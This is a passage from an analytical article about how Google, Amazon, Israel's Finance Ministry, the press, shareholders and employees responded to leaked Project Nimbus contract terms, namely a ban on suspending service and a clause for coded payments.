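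Only one line of Google's response dealt with the documents themselves: "an RFP does not reflect a final contract." That is true in general and would be a good answer if the journalists had seen only Israel's requirements for bidders, but the leaked papers reportedly include a finalised version of the contract. Google did not say that this version was forged, out of date or different from the one it signed. Its lawyer had warned before the bid that the contract would be "non negotiable", which makes it less likely that Israel dropped major demands between the tender and the signing. Until the document is published, outsiders can't rule out that the reporters mistook a late draft for the signed text, which would give Google's point more weight.

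The reporters also asked Google which of Israel's demands it had accepted in the final deal, and it declined to comment, according to The Wire. This is only weak evidence that Google accepted the demands. Google could have resolved the RFP question by saying that the final contract omitted the two clauses, but the contract is confidential, and a company bound by confidentiality might refuse to discuss any terms, even to deny that they exist.

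### How Google's wording compares with 2024

The last part of the statement addressed the suspension ban, at least indirectly. Google said it had been "very clear" about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern Nimbus, and added, "Nothing has changed." Google spokesperson Atle Erlingsson had given The Intercept the same two sentences in December 2024, nearly a year before the leak, when the outlet asked about the Adjusted Terms of Service. In 2025 Google added only a complaint that the new reporting was "yet another attempt to falsely imply otherwise".

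Google's earlier statements were more specific:

| Date | Audience | What Google said about the rules |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 2024 | Wired and Time | Israeli ministries "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy" |
| 30 October 2024 | Google employees | Everything on the public cloud is "subject to our Acceptable Use Policy and our Terms of Service" |
| December 2024 | The Intercept | Google has been clear about "the Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy that govern it" |
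| October 2025 | Several outlets | The same wording as in December 2024 |

Google's statement in the summer of 2024 linked to the public copies of both policies, so readers would have understood that the ordinary rules applied. The later phrase, "the Terms of Service", could also describe the Adjusted Terms. The change may only be stylistic, but Erlingsson used the looser wording when The Intercept had just asked about the Adjusted Terms, and he declined to respond to the contract language about them.

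At a staff question session, an employee asked how Google made sure that Nimbus was consistent with its AI principles. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied that the contract was directed at public cloud work, not classified military information, and that the acceptable use policy and terms of service covered everything on the public cloud. "I can assure you that we take all this seriously," he said.

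Walker named different documents from the one the employee had asked about. He also left out the Adjusted Terms, so if the leaked contract is genuine, his answer was at best incomplete. He may have been relying on Israel's reported promise to follow the acceptable use policy, but he didn't explain whether Google could enforce the policy by suspending a customer.

### Amazon

Amazon denied having any "processes in place to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders", but unlike Google, it did not call the reporting false. Its spokesperson said AWS has a "rigorous global process" for legal orders, in which it checks each request for non-disclosure obligations and keeps it confidential as the law requires.

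Amazon's denial is about its practices, so it doesn't settle whether the clause exists. A company can sign a contract that calls for coded payments without setting up a procedure to make them. Amazon could also argue that a payment doesn't "circumvent" a gag order, and some of the lawyers the Guardian consulted might agree. The denial still has some value, because it would be very hard to defend if Amazon had given its finance staff instructions for sending Israel 1,000 shekels after a secret US demand.

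Amazon also told Engadget that it does not discuss its relationship with customers without their consent, or "have visibility into their workloads" (the programs and data customers run on the cloud). That lack of visibility may explain why Amazon wouldn't notice a breach of its policies, but it doesn't address whether Amazon could suspend Israel after learning of one.

The reference to consent means Israel could let Amazon speak about the contract. Israel has refused to disclose the terms itself, and it is easier for each party to stay silent while the other does.

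Neither company told the reporters whether it had ever made a coded payment, and their silence is not good evidence either way. Admitting a payment would reveal the secret demand and expose the company to prosecution. A company that had never paid could deny it more safely, but it might still decline to answer as a matter of policy, because if it later received a demand and stopped issuing denials, its silence would look like a confession.

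### Israel's Finance Ministry

The ministry had not replied when Android Authority and Engadget published their articles. The Jerusalem Post later published the ministry's full response, which began, "The State of Israel contracts only with law-abiding companies." The ministry called the claim that government suppliers were breaking the law "false, irresponsible, and baseless". It added that more than a hundred cloud suppliers, including Google and Amazon, had strict contractual obligations that guarantee Israel's "vital interests".

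These obligations could well include the suspension ban and the coded payments, and the ministry did not say otherwise. It refused to disclose "private commercial terms" because doing so would legitimise the article's claims. This reason is odd if the claims are wrong, since publishing a contract without the two clauses would discredit the article. But governments often keep procurement terms secret, and the ministry had already withheld the Adjusted Terms in 2024.

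In its reply to +972, the ministry rejected the "insinuation that Israel compels companies to breach the law". That denial is hard to reconcile with the officials' leaked remark about a choice between the contract and the law. The ministry could argue that a company with a choice is not compelled, but that argument would be weak if choosing the law brought heavy penalties. The published fragments don't show what a company would owe for failing to send a coded payment.

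The ministry also accused the article of relying on "agenda-driven talking points fed by interested parties" and of spreading misinformation. It did not identify an error in the description of either clause.

### Criticism in the Israeli press

The Jerusalem Post also criticized the reporters. It wrote that the Guardian had "adopted an anti-Israeli stance throughout the war", described +972 as left-leaning and introduced Yuval Abraham, one of the reporters, as an activist and researcher. Globes opened its story in almost the same words but left out +972's politics.

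A reporter's politics can affect which documents he publishes and which phrases he quotes, and that is a fair concern here because readers have seen only fragments. But the newspaper didn't claim that the documents were false or that the quotations distorted them, and its mention of heavy sanctions for withdrawal supports part of the account it was criticising. It mainly disputed that the terms are improper, arguing that contracts between states and technology giants typically treat the state as a preferred customer and that Israel needs protection against decisions like Microsoft's.

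This is a reasonable defence of the suspension ban, since any government would want assurance that its hospitals and tax offices will not lose their cloud services in a political dispute. It is a weaker defence of the coded payments, because a state can protect itself against losing service without asking a supplier to reveal another country's secret investigation.

### Official and shareholder responses

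As of early December 2026, no legislator, prosecutor or regulator was publicly known to have opened an inquiry into either term. Shareholders of both companies did raise the terms.

Investors in Alphabet, Google's parent company, put forward Proposal 11, asking the board to report on the risks of weak control over customers' and users' data. According to the supporting text, published by the investor network PRI, Google appeared to contradict its acceptable use policy by accepting "alert mechanisms" and limits on its ability to restrict governments' use of its cloud. These are the two reported terms, and the text cites the Guardian article as its source.

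Zevin Asset Management, the Boston investment firm that led the campaign, argued for the proposal in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026). The firm asked whether Alphabet "retains enforceable safeguards in high-risk deployments". It described the leak more cautiously than the proposal had, writing only that some reporting pointed to mechanisms that "may reduce external visibility into data access".

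The supporters managed $1.15 trillion between them, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund also backed the proposal, according to *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026). The Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish civil rights group, and the investment adviser JLens urged shareholders to vote against it because they thought it singled out Israel. Zevin replied that the proposal applied worldwide and did not request a specific assessment of Nimbus. The proposal uses Nimbus as an example, but most of its text is about other matters, such as European privacy fines and a lawsuit over Chrome's "incognito mode".

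In Alphabet's (2026) proxy statement, the board opposed the proposal without mentioning Nimbus, alerts or suspension. It said Google Cloud had procedures to protect customers against "unlawful or excessive requests" from governments. Those procedures apply before data is handed over, while the coded payment would be made afterwards. The board also cited Google's published figures on government requests, but these are totals by country and would not show whether Israel had received a secret warning. US securities rules forbid materially misleading statements in proxy documents, so a specific denial there would have been more convincing than one in the press. However, boards often answer such proposals in general terms, so leaving these subjects out does not mean the board was conceding anything.

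The proposal received 6.03% of the vote on 5 June 2026. This understates its support among ordinary investors, because Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each and account for about 59% of all votes. If all shares voted and every Class B vote went against the proposal, roughly 15% of the Class A votes were in favour. Even a majority might not have made the clauses public, since the proposal let Alphabet leave out proprietary information.

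Amazon's shareholders never got to vote on a similar resolution filed by the American Baptist Home Mission Societies, a church organisation. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Shareholder Resolution Targets AI Work With Israel, DHS* (2025) reported the filing less than seven weeks after the leak. The resolution's text, which appears in IPJC's *Alignment Report* (2026), asked for a report on whether Amazon's AI sales match its responsible AI policy, and cited both terms. Its statement that the contract "requires AWS to violate court-imposed gag orders" went further than the evidence, since the lawyers the Guardian consulted disagreed about whether a payment would violate such an order.

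Amazon did not have to address that claim. Its lawyer argued that the resolution repeated earlier proposals, and that the latest of these had won too little support in 2024, at 16.8%, to earn another vote. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026) reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, replied on 30 January 2026 that it would not object to Amazon excluding the resolution. The regulator had by then largely stopped judging such disputes, so its reply did not assess the Nimbus terms. According to PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*, the church organisation and other investors urged votes against four Amazon directors over the exclusion of new proposals.

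### Employees and campaigners

EFF, an American digital rights group, wrote to Google and Amazon about Nimbus in late 2024. In April 2026 it reported that Amazon had ignored its letters and that Google had repeatedly promised a reply but taken no meaningful action. The group wanted both companies to commit to suspending or restricting services wherever there was a credible risk of serious human rights harm. If the leaked contract is accurate, keeping that commitment in Israel would breach the contract.

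Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, officially resigned on 20 October 2026 after more than a year of internal protest over Nimbus. Her protest began before the leak, and Breese reported that her final reason for leaving was Google's April 2026 AI contract with the Pentagon. Shortly after she resigned, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce a contract clause that bars former employees from criticising it. This could make it easier for people who know about Nimbus to speak, although it does not permit them to reveal a confidential contract.

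A group at Amazon called Amazon Worker Intifada started an internal and a public petition after the November 2026 report on the army's photographs. *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026) describes the group's demands, which include an end to sales of facial recognition technology to Israel. Meeting that demand would require Amazon to withdraw a service from Israel, which the suspension ban reportedly forbids.
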